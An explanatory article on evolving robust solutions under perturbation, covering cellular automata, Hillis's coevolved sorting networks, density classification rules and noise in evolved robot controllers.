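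The 101-step automaton is far from simple, since its unperturbed run uses all but three of the 64 neighborhoods in its rule. Testing under perturbation lets selection act on the other three as well, but here they had little overall effect. The 64 variants of the rule that differ only in those three outcomes sometimes responded very differently to the same perturbation, but their lifetime distributions over all single perturbations had very similar shapes.

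### Open questions in the working notes

The project's notebooks also contain working notes, which are questions and guesses rather than findings. In one notebook on Wolfram Cloud, the writer points out that a search can't try every perturbation, so a rule has to "generalize" from those it is tested on. The writer guesses that a rule will later survive the same share of perturbations as it did during the search.

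This guess seems too optimistic, because the 101-step automaton survived all 11 of its tests but not all 4,383 single perturbations. A fair estimate requires perturbations that weren't used in the selection. Still, much of the automaton's tolerance carried over to other single changes. It carried over less well to two changes and hardly at all to three, neither of which the search had tested.

*Perturbation Sensitivity Plots of Potential Example Rules* describes robustness to changes in the rule itself as "much harder" to evolve than robustness to perturbations of the pattern, for reasons it calls unclear. One possible reason is that a mutation that changes the outcome for one neighborhood takes effect everywhere that neighborhood occurs. If the 1,461 cells were spread evenly over the 61 neighborhoods in use, one mutation would directly affect about 24 cells, and the automaton already copes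 badly when three are disturbed.

The other question is whether requiring robustness to every perturbation would leave only "trivial evolution (?)", in the same notebook's words. It would if each rule's fitness were its shortest lifetime under any perturbation. One possible perturbation blanks the starting cell, after which nothing can grow, so every rule would have a fitness of 0 and selection couldn't favor one over another. Protecting the starting cell wouldn't fully solve the problem, because whenever a pattern narrows to a single colored cell, blanking that cell kills it. Its worst-case lifetime therefore can't extend past that step.

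A search could instead require a rule to survive most perturbations. *Biomedicine 02* considers using the median or mean lifetime as the fitness. One fatal perturbation would hardly change the median, but a rule could also die early in almost half of its perturbed runs without losing any fitness.

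## Sorting networks evolved against changing test inputs

A sorting network can be right on every possible input, and a computer can check them all, whereas some perturbations always kill an automaton evolved for lifetime. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, W. Daniel Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks together with the tests that scored them. His best network used 61 comparisons, while the best from ordinary evolution used 65 and the best designed by hand used 60.

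### Checking a network completely

A sorting network holds values on numbered lines and applies a list of comparators to them. Each comparator, written as a pair of lines such as (0,1), compares the values on those lines and swaps them if the larger one is on the lower-numbered line. The list doesn't depend on the values, so engineers can build it into a chip, where comparators on separate lines run at the same time.

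*Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) gives a smallest possible network for four inputs. It has five comparators, which sort the row 4 2 3 1 as follows:

1. (0,1) gives 2 4 3 1.
2. (2,3) gives 2 4 1 3.
3. (0,2) gives 1 4 2 3.
4. (1,3) gives 1 3 2 4.
5. (1,2) gives 1 2 3 4.

Sixteen different values can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, too many to test. But by the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every string of 16 zeros and ones also sorts every list of 16 values, so testing the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such strings is enough.

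The principle can be proved by replacing every number above a chosen threshold with 1 and every other number with 0. A comparator moves these marks just as it moves the numbers, except that it may swap two equal marks, which makes no difference. If a network fails on some list, it leaves a larger number ahead of a smaller one. With the threshold between those two numbers, it also leaves a 1 ahead of a 0, so it fails on a string of zeros and ones too.

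Without its last comparator, for example, the four-input network turns 4 2 3 1 into 1 3 2 4. Replacing 1 and 2 with 0, and 3 and 4 with 1, makes the input 1010 and the output 0101, which isn't sorted. The shortened network also fails on 0101, 0110 and 1001, but it sorts the other 12 four-bit strings. The four failing inputs are those with one 0 and one 1 on lines 0 and 1, and one of each on lines 2 and 3.

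Flipping a single input bit can make the shortened network fail. It correctly sorts 0100 into 0001, but if the last input bit changes to 1, the input becomes 0101 and the output is unsorted. Eight of the 12 strings it sorts are one flip away from a string it fails to sort.

Every flip also changes the number of ones and therefore the correct output, as in parity. If robustness means giving the correct output after the input changes, a network is robust exactly when it sorts every input correctly. That does not make it robust to damage. If a network has the fewest possible comparators, removing any one must break it, because otherwise a smaller network would also work.

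### Short networks that are almost right

Wolfram notes in *Sorting networks* that a sorting network needs far fewer comparators if it is allowed to sort even one string of zeros and ones incorrectly. With three inputs, sorting all eight strings takes three comparators. Two comparators, (0,1) followed by (1,2), sort every string except 110. Reversing their order makes 100 the only failure instead.

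A search that rewards short networks therefore favors ones that fail on a few strings, unless its tests happen to include those strings. If a 16-input network fails on a single string, 100 random strings have a 0.15% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 196,000 random strings, three times as many as exist, because random draws repeat. Testing every string once takes a third as many tests and is certain to find the failure.

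Complete testing gets harder as networks grow. *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?* (2021) tested networks for sorting 30 values on 100 cases, and those that passed all 100 could earn a bonus for having fewer comparators. Even if every case was a list of 30 different numbers, which is equivalent to 31 strings of zeros and ones, the tests covered at most about 2,900 of roughly a billion possible strings. This setup suited a comparison of search methods, but it also rewarded networks for dropping comparators that only the untested strings needed.

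### Hillis's networks and parasites

Hillis chose 16 inputs because people had competed for years to sort that many with the fewest comparators. In 1962, Bose and Nelson conjectured that their network of 65 comparators was the smallest possible, but others had found smaller ones by 1964.

| Network for 16 inputs | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
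| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolution alone | 65 |
| Hillis, evolution with evolving tests | 61 |

Evolution has trouble with this problem because, as *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) points out, improving a network may first require making it longer or letting it sort fewer inputs correctly. Hillis made room for longer networks by giving each one two copies of its instructions, like paired chromosomes. Each copy had one comparator at each of 60 positions. Where the copies agreed, the network used that comparator once, and where they differed, it used both. Networks could therefore have 60 to 120 comparators, so the search could match Green's record of 60 but not beat it.

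This encoding also favored shorter networks, although the score measured only how well they sorted. A parent passes on just one comparator from each position. If its two copies differ there and the network needs both comparators, an offspring may inherit only one of them and fail. Networks whose copies agreed almost everywhere therefore had more reliable offspring.

Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid. In every generation, he scored them on a random sample of inputs and let the better half breed, each with a nearby network. He started them all with the same 32 comparators, a pattern that opens most of the smallest known networks. In Green's network, this opening compares every pair of lines whose numbers differ in one binary digit. After those 32 comparators, only 168 different rows of zeros and ones can occur. The human-designed opening therefore did much of the sorting, and evolution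 had to find the remaining 28 or more comparators.

When the tests didn't evolve, one solution or a few equally good ones appeared early and spread until they filled the grid. Where two different solutions met, their offspring usually didn't work, and progress stopped. Hillis blamed local optima, solutions that can improve only by first getting worse. He also found that after a few generations almost every surviving network sorted almost every test, so their scores barely differed.

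He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 tests at one grid location, and its score was the number of tests the network there failed. This process, called coevolution, selected networks for passing tests and parasites for exposing failures. According to *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, researchers later used the same scheme for the traveling salesperson problem and for neural networks that classify data, among other tasks.

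Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. Testing also took less computation. Trying every network on all 65,536 strings would have required 4.3 billion tests per generation, but 15 tests per network required fewer than a million.

Hillis reports that the runs with parasites were "consistently better and faster", but he gives only the size of the best network from each method and not the number of runs. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but doesn't report the results. His comparison therefore shows that evolving the tests worked better than using his original random samples, but not how much of the gain came from evolving the tests rather than just varying them.

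### Why evolving tests find rare failures

Suppose a network keeps Green's opening intact but fails to sort one of the 168 rows that can follow it. On average, 390 input strings lead to each row, so the network fails on about 0.6% of all strings. It passes 15 random tests about 91% of the time. If the next generation is tested on new random strings, they probably won't include the one that exposed the flaw.

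With coevolution, the string that exposes the flaw stays in the population. A parasite that contains it scores a point while similar parasites score none, so it is more likely to breed. Its offspring are placed nearby, where many of the networks are probably relatives with the same flaw. The string spreads until most copies of the flawed network are tested on it and fail, which gives a clear advantage to any variant without the flaw.

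The penalty for a flaw also rises with the number of networks that share it. Hillis notes that a large group of imperfect networks becomes a target for the tests, which makes the population less likely to settle on one flawed design. Unlike an accepted rule in Wolfram's searches, a network cannot survive on a single lucky result, because its descendants are tested again in every generation.

Selection can spread a test string only once some parasite contains it. A set of tests that comes close to exposing a flaw scores no better than one that doesn't come close, so the first test that exposes the flaw has to arise by chance mutation. Hillis's parasites held about a million tests in all, which made this likely for flaws like the one above.

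Coevolution thus moves the score from average fitness toward worst-case fitness without trying every input. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) calls such problems test-based and notes that the theory of how coevolution works on them is still incomplete. It begins to develop that theory by analyzing a deliberately simple problem.

### How coevolution fails

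The two flawed three-input networks show how coevolution can go in circles. Suppose the search allows only two comparators and most networks are (0,1), (1,2), which fail on 110. The test 110 spreads, and networks with the comparators in the opposite order replace them. The new networks sort 110 correctly but fail on 100, which differs only in the middle bit. The test 100 then spreads, and the original networks come back. Each change improves performance against the current tests or networks, but the best network still sorts only seven of the eight possible strings.

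This is called cycling, and *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) says it is more likely when the contest is intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no option beats all the others. The example also involves forgetting, which *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes as losing the evolved ability to beat an opponent. Once 110 has disappeared from the tests, failing to sort it no longer lowers a network's score. A related failure is overspecialization, in which candidates learn to beat some opponents and neglect the rest.

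An archive can prevent this kind of forgetting. If the search keeps 110 as a test after networks stop failing it, both orders of the two comparators fail one of the stored tests. Adding a third comparator gives (0,1), (1,2), (0,1), which passes both tests and sorts every input. Pareto archives, which are more elaborate, keep a candidate unless another does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. They can grow large because two candidates with different weaknesses both stay.

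Coevolution also stalls when the tests are so hard that every candidate fails them all, or so easy that every candidate passes. All candidates then score the same, so selection can't favor any of them and mutations accumulate at random. This failure is called disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, expected it in sorting because difficult lists are much easier to evolve than good networks early in a search. Hillis's preset comparators may have protected his search by giving the networks a head start.

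Cartlidge and Bullock first studied disengagement in a simple game in which the player with more ones wins. Each host had one string of 100 bits. Each parasite had three strings and scored a point for each position where any of the three had a 1, so a random parasite scored 87.5 on average and a random host 50. When parasites earned fitness for every win, they beat all the hosts almost immediately, and the hosts never caught up. When parasites instead earned the most fitness by losing a quarter of their games, the two populations stayed engaged in every run.

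They then tried both ways of scoring on networks with 13 inputs and 45 comparators. Each parasite held 40 unsorted lists, and a network earned fitness for each list it sorted completely. They ran every condition 30 times and used the zero-one principle to measure the best networks on all possible inputs. Milder parasites led to better networks in populations of 25, and the advantage shrank as the population grew to 50 and then 100.

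That pattern fits disengagement, since all the candidates are more likely to get the same result when the population is small. But the researchers didn't measure disengagement directly in the sorting runs, and they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive. They also suspect that mild parasites kept hosts in the bit game from reaching a perfect score. If tests lose fitness for being too hard, the last few errors may remain, which matters when the goal is an exact solution. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed making the tests milder only while the populations are disengaged.

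Other fixes keep the opponents varied. *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being* (2022) mentions spatial grids like Hillis's. It also describes the "friendly competitor", a method that evolves one population of tests against two populations of candidates, one friendly to the tests and one hostile. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* presents an algorithm that accounts for the difference in difficulty between the two sides' tasks.

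*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) claimed that no competitive experiment had yet shown long-term global progress. Hillis's result is some evidence against such a broad claim, because the size of a network doesn't depend on which tests it faced. But he reports a best result rather than a record of improvement over time. Most competitions have no fixed measure like size, so cycling can easily look like progress.

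### Smaller networks since 1990

Cartlidge and Bullock credit a coevolutionary algorithm with finding the 45-comparator network for 13 inputs, which is still the smallest known, although the minimum could be as low as 43 (*Optimal sorting networks*, checked in August 2026). But candidate networks can also coevolve by competing with one another, so this result isn't necessarily evidence that evolving the tests helps.

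No known sorting network for 16 inputs uses fewer comparators than Green's, which has 60. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* gives 57 as the proven lower limit, so networks with 57, 58 or 59 have not been ruled out. His evolutionary search program, SorterHunter, found another network with 60 comparators and independently arrived at the same last three layers as Green's.

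SorterHunter did better on larger networks. Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, had combined evolution with the symmetry of the sorting problem to reach sizes that earlier searches couldn't handle. Dobbelaere lists these improvements on their results:

| Inputs | Valsalam and Miikkulainen | SorterHunter | Proven lower limit |
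|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 78 | 77 | 68 |
| 19 | 86 | 85 | 73 |
| 20 | 92 | 91 | 78 |
| 21 | 102 | 99 | 84 |
| 22 | 108 | 106 | 89 |

Evolving the tests is less necessary for these sizes than it was in 1990, because complete testing now takes little computing time. On single bits, a comparator is an AND for the lower line and an OR for the higher one, and a modern processor can apply either to 64 strings at once. Testing a 60-comparator network on all 65,536 strings takes about 123,000 such operations, which is well under a millisecond. Fixing the opening reduces the testing further. With Green's opening, a search needs only the 168 strings it can output, about ten times as many tests as one of Hillis's parasites held. The corresponding opening for 32 inputs leaves 7,581 strings out of 4.3 billion.

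A count of this kind also guided a search that didn't use evolution. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lowered the record for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 layers to 13, where a layer is a group of comparators that can run at the same time. The search considered only mirror-symmetric networks and built the sixth layer one comparator at a time, keeping the partial networks that can produce the fewest different outputs.

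The smallest known networks for 30 to 32 inputs still come from Batcher's method of merging smaller ones. For 32 inputs, two 60-comparator networks sort 16 values each, and 65 more comparators merge the results, for a total of 185. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (October 2026) reported that language-model agents had used an evolutionary search like SorterHunter's to look for a 31-input network with 179 comparators, but only matched the record of 180. An agent that never saw the original test program wrote its own checker, which confirmed the result.

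## Majority voting by cellular automata, where one changed cell can change the right answer

Flipping one input bit always changes the correct output of a sorting network, but in majority voting most flips should leave the answer unchanged and a few should reverse it. The density classification task asks a two-color cellular automaton to turn every cell to the color that had the majority in the starting row. When researchers at the Santa Fe Institute evolved automata for this task in the 1990s, most searches produced crude rules that got roughly 60 to 65% of random rows right. A later search found a rule that got 86% right. No single rule can be right on every row of every length, but two rules applied one after the other can be.

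### When a flip should reverse the answer

The colors are 0 and 1, and the usual row has 149 cells, an odd number so that there are no ties. The row forms a ring, with the last cell next to the first. If most cells start as 1, every cell has to become 1 and stay 1. Otherwise every cell has to become 0 and stay 0. An ordinary program would count the 1s, but each cell of an automaton reads only a few nearby cells.

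Suppose a row has 75 ones and 74 zeros. Flipping any of the ones gives the zeros the majority, so the answer must change. Flipping a zero only widens the lead. If each cell of the starting row is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance of such a close split is

P(74 or 75 ones) = 2 × C(149, 74) / 2¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.130

where C(149, 74) is the number of ways to choose 74 cells out of 149. In these rows, 75 of the 149 possible flips reverse the correct answer. Over all random rows, that makes about 6.5% of single flips, compared with every flip for parity.

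Most random rows have a small majority. The number of ones has a standard deviation of about six, and in 59% of rows, flipping five or fewer well-chosen cells reverses the right answer.

### What the searches found

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, let each cell read itself and three neighbors on each side. These seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns. A rule is a string of 128 bits that gives the outcome for each pattern, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Smaller neighborhoods had given poor results. None of the 256 three-cell rules did better than about 50%, and the best five-cell rule from 300 searches reached 58%.

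Each search evolved a population of 100 rules for 100 generations. In every generation, it ran all the rules on 100 new starting rows and counted a row as correct only if all 149 cells had the right color within 298 steps. It copied the 20 best rules unchanged into the next generation and made the other 80 by splicing together pairs of those 20 and flipping about two bits in each result.

The researchers then measured accuracy on 10,000 random rows, which are harder than the rows used in the search because their color splits are closer to even. They also tested the rules on longer rings. The table gives one rule of each kind that evolved and a hand-designed rule that gives each cell the majority color of its seven-cell neighborhood.

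| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of seven cells | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Default | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Block-expanding | 64.3% | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| Particle | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

Default rules turn almost every row to the same color, so they are right half the time. Eleven of the 300 searches ended with a default rule.

Another 280 searches ended with block-expanding rules. The one in the table turns the row to 0s unless it contains a block of at least seven 1s, which then grows until it fills the ring. Such a block is only weak evidence of a majority of 1s when the split is close. A block starts wherever a 0 comes just before seven 1s, with probability 1/256 at each position. The chance of at least one block on a random ring of 149 cells is therefore about 1 − e^(−149/256), or 44%. It rises to 90% for 599 cells and 98% for 999, so on long rings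 the rule turns nearly every random row to 1s.

A block-expanding rule also responds to the wrong flips. If a row has 60 ones and seven of them form its only block, the rule wrongly turns the row to 1s, and flipping one cell of that block can change the outcome to 0s although the majority hasn't changed. If a row is split 75 to 74 and has no long block, flipping one of the 75 majority cells should reverse the answer but usually has no effect on it.

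Only nine searches found particle rules, which compare the sizes of whole regions. The seven-cell majority rule shows why this is difficult. Where a region of 1s meets a region of 0s, the last 1 has four 1s, counting itself, and three 0s in its neighborhood, so it stays 1. The first 0 has four 0s and three 1s, so it stays 0, and the border never moves.

In the best particle rule, a border with the 1s on the left also stays in place. But where the 0s are on the left, a checkerboard of alternating colors appears and widens in both directions, removing equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, give the speeds of the borders for a very similar rule. Ignoring the width of the borders themselves, a ring with one region of 70 zeros and one of 79 ones would develop like this:

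1. The checkerboard removes one 0 and one 1 per step. After 70 steps the 0s are gone and nine 1s remain.
2. The remaining 1s now border the checkerboard on both sides. They advance by three cells per step on one side and retreat by one on the other, a net gain of two.
3. After 70 more steps, the 1s have replaced all 140 cells of the checkerboard.

A random row first settles into solid regions, and the count becomes inexact during this step. A stretch with only slightly more 1s than 0s can turn into a solid region of 1s, and if enough stretches do this, the minority value ends up with the larger regions. In the search that produced the best particle rule, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 69.1% between generations 17 and 18, when a drifting border became stationary and the comparison of region sizes became unbiased. By generation 64, accuracy was 77.5%.

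### How the starting rows shaped the rules

Crutchfield and colleagues chose their training rows so that every share of 1s, from none to all, was about equally likely. Only about 1.3% of these rows have 74 or 75 ones, a tenth of the share among random rows. A rule that got every row with 70 to 79 ones wrong and all the others right would have a fitness of 93% in the search but an accuracy of only 41% on random rows. Real block-expanding rules had a milder form of this problem. Mitchell and colleagues report one with a fitness of about 90% and an accuracy of 65%.

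Training on random rows from the start didn't work either, because the 0s and 1s were so closely split that the search rarely improved on its first rules. Rows with evenly spread proportions of 1s included easy cases to start with, but the set became too easy once the population had rules that could expand blocks.

Early success with those easy cases could also hold back the search later. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber point out in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations* that the task treats the two colors alike, since swapping them in the starting row should swap them in the answer. Default and block-expanding rules favor one color, which raises their fitness quickly but ultimately keeps the search from reaching the best strategies.

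A slight imbalance in the training rows can bias evolution toward 1s or 0s. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield explain in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* that if 51% of the rows have a majority of 1s, a rule that turns everything to 1s scores 51% and one that turns everything to 0s scores 49%. In the first generation, when all the rules score close to 50%, that difference can determine which ones survive, and the bias can last for many generations. They therefore made 1s the majority in exactly half of the rows and 0s the majority in the other half.

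Early tests also produced rules that were overfitted to the stopping time. When every run lasted the same number of steps and the set of starting rows was small and fixed, some evolved rules made the row alternate between all 0s and all 1s. These rules gave the right answer at the step when the run stopped but would have been wrong one step later, and they did very poorly on other starting rows. In the main experiments, the researchers chose a new stopping time at random for each rule, with a mean of 320 steps, and new starting rows in every generation. The random stopping time is a form of perturbation-tested selection, because a rule that keeps alternating will not reliably be right when the run stops.

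### A hand-designed rule and later evolved ones

In 1978, Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed a rule that behaves very similarly to the best particle rule. A cell that is 0 takes the majority value among itself, its left neighbor and the cell three places to its left. A cell that is 1 does the same with the cells to its right. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the rule was meant to store a single bit rather than to classify rows. The bit was stored as a row of nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s, and had to survive small errors that kept occurring.

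The Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule makes its mistakes on rows with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* puts the error rate on these rows at about 20%, while Fukś's *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* puts it at about 30%. *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations* found that the rule did no better than chance at an even split. The estimates probably differ because the researchers used rows at different distances from an even split.

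According to Crutchfield and colleagues, Andre, Bennett and Koza used about 2,500 times as much computation as the original searches to evolve a seven-cell rule that was right on 82.8% of random 149-cell rows. On 999-cell rows its accuracy was 72.3%, slightly below that of the best original particle rule. The extra computation had improved accuracy mainly at the length used in training.

Juillé and Pollack got further by changing the tests during the search. They rewarded starting rows whose share of 1s helped distinguish better rules from worse ones, which kept the tests from being too easy or too hard for the current population. More of their searches found particle rules, and the best rule was 86.3% accurate on 149 cells, 82.2% on 599 and 80.4% on 999. Its accuracy still fell faster with length than that of the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule. Both searches used more effective tests or more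 computation, but neither stopped accuracy from depending on row length.

*Gene Expression Programming* later reported two evolved rules with accuracies of about 82.5% and said they beat every human-written rule and the rule evolved by Andre and colleagues. Crutchfield and colleagues measured Andre's rule at 82.8%, but a sample of 10,000 rows can't reliably distinguish the two accuracies. Both are well below Juillé and Pollack's 86.3%.

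### Why no single rule is perfect

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-color automaton of this kind can classify every row correctly at every length. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* (Capcarrère and Sipper, 2001) helps explain why by proving that a perfect classifier must keep the density of 1s the same throughout the run.

Suppose a perfect rule exists in which each cell reads three neighbors on each side. It must leave a row of all 0s or all 1s unchanged. Now suppose it reduces the number of 1s in some other row.

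1. Put 13 copies of that row side by side on a larger ring, and add a solid block of 0s or 1s so that the 1s have a majority of exactly one.
2. Run the rule for one step. Each copy loses at least one 1, so together they lose at least 13. The solid block stays as it is.
3. Cells near the two joints between the copies and the block may behave differently, because they read both. There are at most three such cells on each side of a joint, or 12 in all, so they can add back at most 12 ones.
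4. The 0s now have the majority. This new row is also a possible starting row, so the perfect rule must turn it to all 0s. But the original row had a majority of 1s, so the answer is wrong.

If the rule instead increases the number of 1s in some row, the same construction works with the 0s ahead by one. The number of 1s can therefore never change. But the task requires a row containing both 1s and 0s to become all 1s or all 0s, which would change that number.

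The proof in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) also relies on the observation that a row which has crossed the threshold is itself a new input. It extends the result to automata that update at random and to grids of more dimensions. Chau extends it to more than two colors in *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*. Random updates can still achieve any desired accuracy short of perfection, as Fatès showed in 2011 (cited in *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules*, 2014).

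The impossibility proof applies to a single rule that must work on rings of every length. If only rings of 149 cells matter, a rule that lets each cell read 74 neighbors on each side solves the task, because every cell can count the whole ring. The proof doesn't give a limit for seven-cell rules at that length, but Crutchfield and colleagues estimated one near 85% from the best known results.

### Two rules in sequence

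Fukś solved the task exactly with two rules that each update a cell based on a neighborhood of three cells. The first is rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Cars never appear or disappear, so the number of 1s stays constant, but the cars spread out. On a ring of L cells, after (L − 2)/2 steps, rounded down, no two 1s are adjacent if the 0s have the majority, and no two 0s are adjacent if the 1s do.

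The second is rule 232, the three-cell majority rule. If the row contains adjacent 0s but no adjacent 1s, every 1 has a 0 on both sides, and the blocks of 0s grow until they fill the ring. The same happens with 0s and 1s swapped. This takes at most (L − 1)/2 steps, also rounded down. A ring of 149 cells therefore needs 73 steps of rule 184 and 74 of rule 232.

A ring of seven cells is small enough to follow by hand. The two starting rows below differ only in the fourth cell.

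| Step | Rule applied | Three 1s at the start | Four 1s at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1110000 | 1111000 |
| 1 | 184 | 1101000 | 1110100 |
| 2 | 184 | 1010100 | 1101010 |
| 3 | 232 | 0101000 | 1110101 |
| 4 | 232 | 0010000 | 1111011 |
| 5 | 232 | 0000000 | 1111111 |

Fukś's solution drops the assumption that every cell follows the same rule at every step. Rule 232 would misclassify many rows, but this doesn't matter because it only receives rows that rule 184 has prepared. The drawback, as Crutchfield and colleagues note, is that the solution needs a central controller to count the steps and signal all the cells to switch rules. The controller also needs the length of the ring.

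Capcarrère, Sipper and Tomassini dropped a different assumption, that the final row must be a single color, and solved the task with rule 184 alone. In their version, any adjacent 1s in the final row mean that the 1s had the majority, and any adjacent 0s mean that the 0s did. Rule 184 can produce this output even though it keeps the number of 1s constant, which prevents it from turning a mixed row a single color. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) remarks that relaxing one condition of the task is often enough to allow a perfect solution.

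Fukś suggested evolving pairs of rules to see how easily a search would find a pair that works together. An exact pair exists, but evolution might not be able to reach it. Rule 184 alone never turns a mixed row to one color, so it would score nothing until it had a suitable partner.

### Faults during the run

A fault changes a cell while the automaton is running. The starting row has already determined the right answer, so the output should stay the same even if the fault reverses the current majority. In *Evolution of Parallel Cellular Machines*, Sipper (1997) tested the effect of random faults on evolved automata whose cells could follow different rules. They tolerated a certain level of faults, and their performance declined gradually. This shows that some evolved automata can tolerate faults during a run, but not that they respond correctly to a changed starting row.

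An automaton that classifies every starting row correctly can still fail after a fault. In the seven-cell example with three 1s, if a fault at step 3 changes the third cell of 0101000, the row becomes 0111000. The three adjacent 1s never change under rule 232, so the ring never becomes all 0s. The Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule classifies fewer starting rows correctly, but it is better at erasing errors once the ring is almost uniform. For example, it erases a pair of adjacent 1s in a ring of 0s within two steps.

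For close splits, the two kinds of robustness conflict. An ordinary automaton has no record of the starting row except the current one. Suppose a rule keeps 75 ones after its first step and a fault then flips one of them. The rule would have to turn the resulting row of 74 ones to all 0s if it were a starting row, but to all 1s to recover from the fault. It can't do both, because the row is the same in either case. A larger majority leaves room for a few faults, so a search could reasonably require tolerance to them on rows far from an even split.

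### Scoring changed starting rows

As with parity, requiring the same output after every single flip would be the wrong goal, because only a rule that gives every row the same answer could meet it. Using the requirement as a worst-case score instead of an absolute condition is less harmful, but a search using that score would still rank some wrong classifiers above a perfect one. Suppose a classifier gets credit for a random row only if it gives that row's correct answer both before and after every possible single flip. A perfect classifier loses credit for all rows with 74 or 75 ones, so it scores 87.0%. A classifier that answers 1 whenever there are at least 74 ones is wrong on every row with exactly 74 ones, or 6.5% of random rows. But it loses credit only for rows with 73 or 74 ones, which are slightly less common than rows with 74 or 75, so it scores 87.2%.

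The remedy is to recalculate the correct answer after each flip, which only requires counting the 1s. A search could use pairs of starting rows, one with 75 ones and the other identical except that a single 1 is changed to 0, and give a rule credit only if it gets both right. Default rules would score nothing on these pairs, but early in a search hardly any other rule would score either, so the search would have to begin with easier rows and add the pairs gradually as the rules improved.

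## Robot controllers and a circuit evolved under fixed conditions

A researcher can list every possible change to one cell of a starting row, but not every possible difference between a simulated robot and a real one, or between two chips of the same model. In the 1990s, several researchers found that controllers and circuits evolved under fixed conditions depended on those conditions. Nick Jakobi and his colleagues at the University of Sussex added noise to a robot simulation, and the controllers they evolved transferred best to the real robot when the noise was about as strong as in reality. Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, evolved a circuit that depended on the temperature and on the particular chip it ran on. To prevent this, he proposed testing every candidate on several chips under different conditions.

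### Steering down a corridor

In *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World* (1994), Craig Reynolds evolved programs that steer a simulated vehicle along a corridor without hitting the walls. The programs read distances from range sensors, whose number and direction also evolved. When every test was identical and free of noise, the evolved programs relied on coincidental details of the sensors and surroundings. Reynolds added noise to the sensors and the steering, which discouraged brittle programs.

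Suppose the vehicle has to turn at a bend, and one sensor happens to read between 3.20 and 3.21 at the right moment and at no other time. A program that turns only when the sensor reads in this range passes the noise-free test every time. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reading at the right moment falls in the range at most 8% of the time, so the vehicle usually misses the turn. A program that turns whenever the wall ahead is closer than some distance may turn slightly early or late, but it can still get around the bend.

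### Three levels of noise

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a careful simulation with the right amount of noise could prevent this failure. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, with eight sensors that can measure either ambient light or infrared light reflected from nearby objects. Small neural networks controlled it, and evolution set their connections and thresholds.

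The simulation consisted of equations for the wheels and sensors, which the researchers fitted to measurements from the real robot. One task was to drive around a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. The fitness was

F = V × (1 − √D)

where V is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial and D is the size of the summed difference between the left and right wheels, both scaled to a standard range. Left and right turns cancel in D, so the formula favors robots that drive fast and turn both ways. It has no separate penalty for coming close to objects, because a robot can't keep moving fast in a cluttered arena without avoiding them. In the other task, the robot had to approach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena.

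Each search tested 1,000 controllers in two 20-second trials each. For obstacle avoidance, this took about 40 minutes on a workstation. The same trials on a real robot would have taken 11 hours.

The researchers ran five searches for each task at each of three noise levels. The simulated sensors and motors had no noise, noise with the standard deviation measured on the real robot, or noise with twice that standard deviation. They then rated the evolved controllers out of 10 for how well they behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation.

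| Task | Noise | Behavior in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Across both tasks, the match averaged 7.9 with measured noise, 5.9 with none and 6.1 with double noise. With ten controllers at each level, chance would rarely produce gaps of about two points, but it could easily produce the smaller gaps in the behavior scores. The researchers did the scoring themselves, so their expectations may have affected the results. Experiments by Schultz and colleagues from 1990 also found an advantage in realistic noise. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* cites them together with *Noise and The Reality Gap* as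 evidence that simulations should match real conditions closely.

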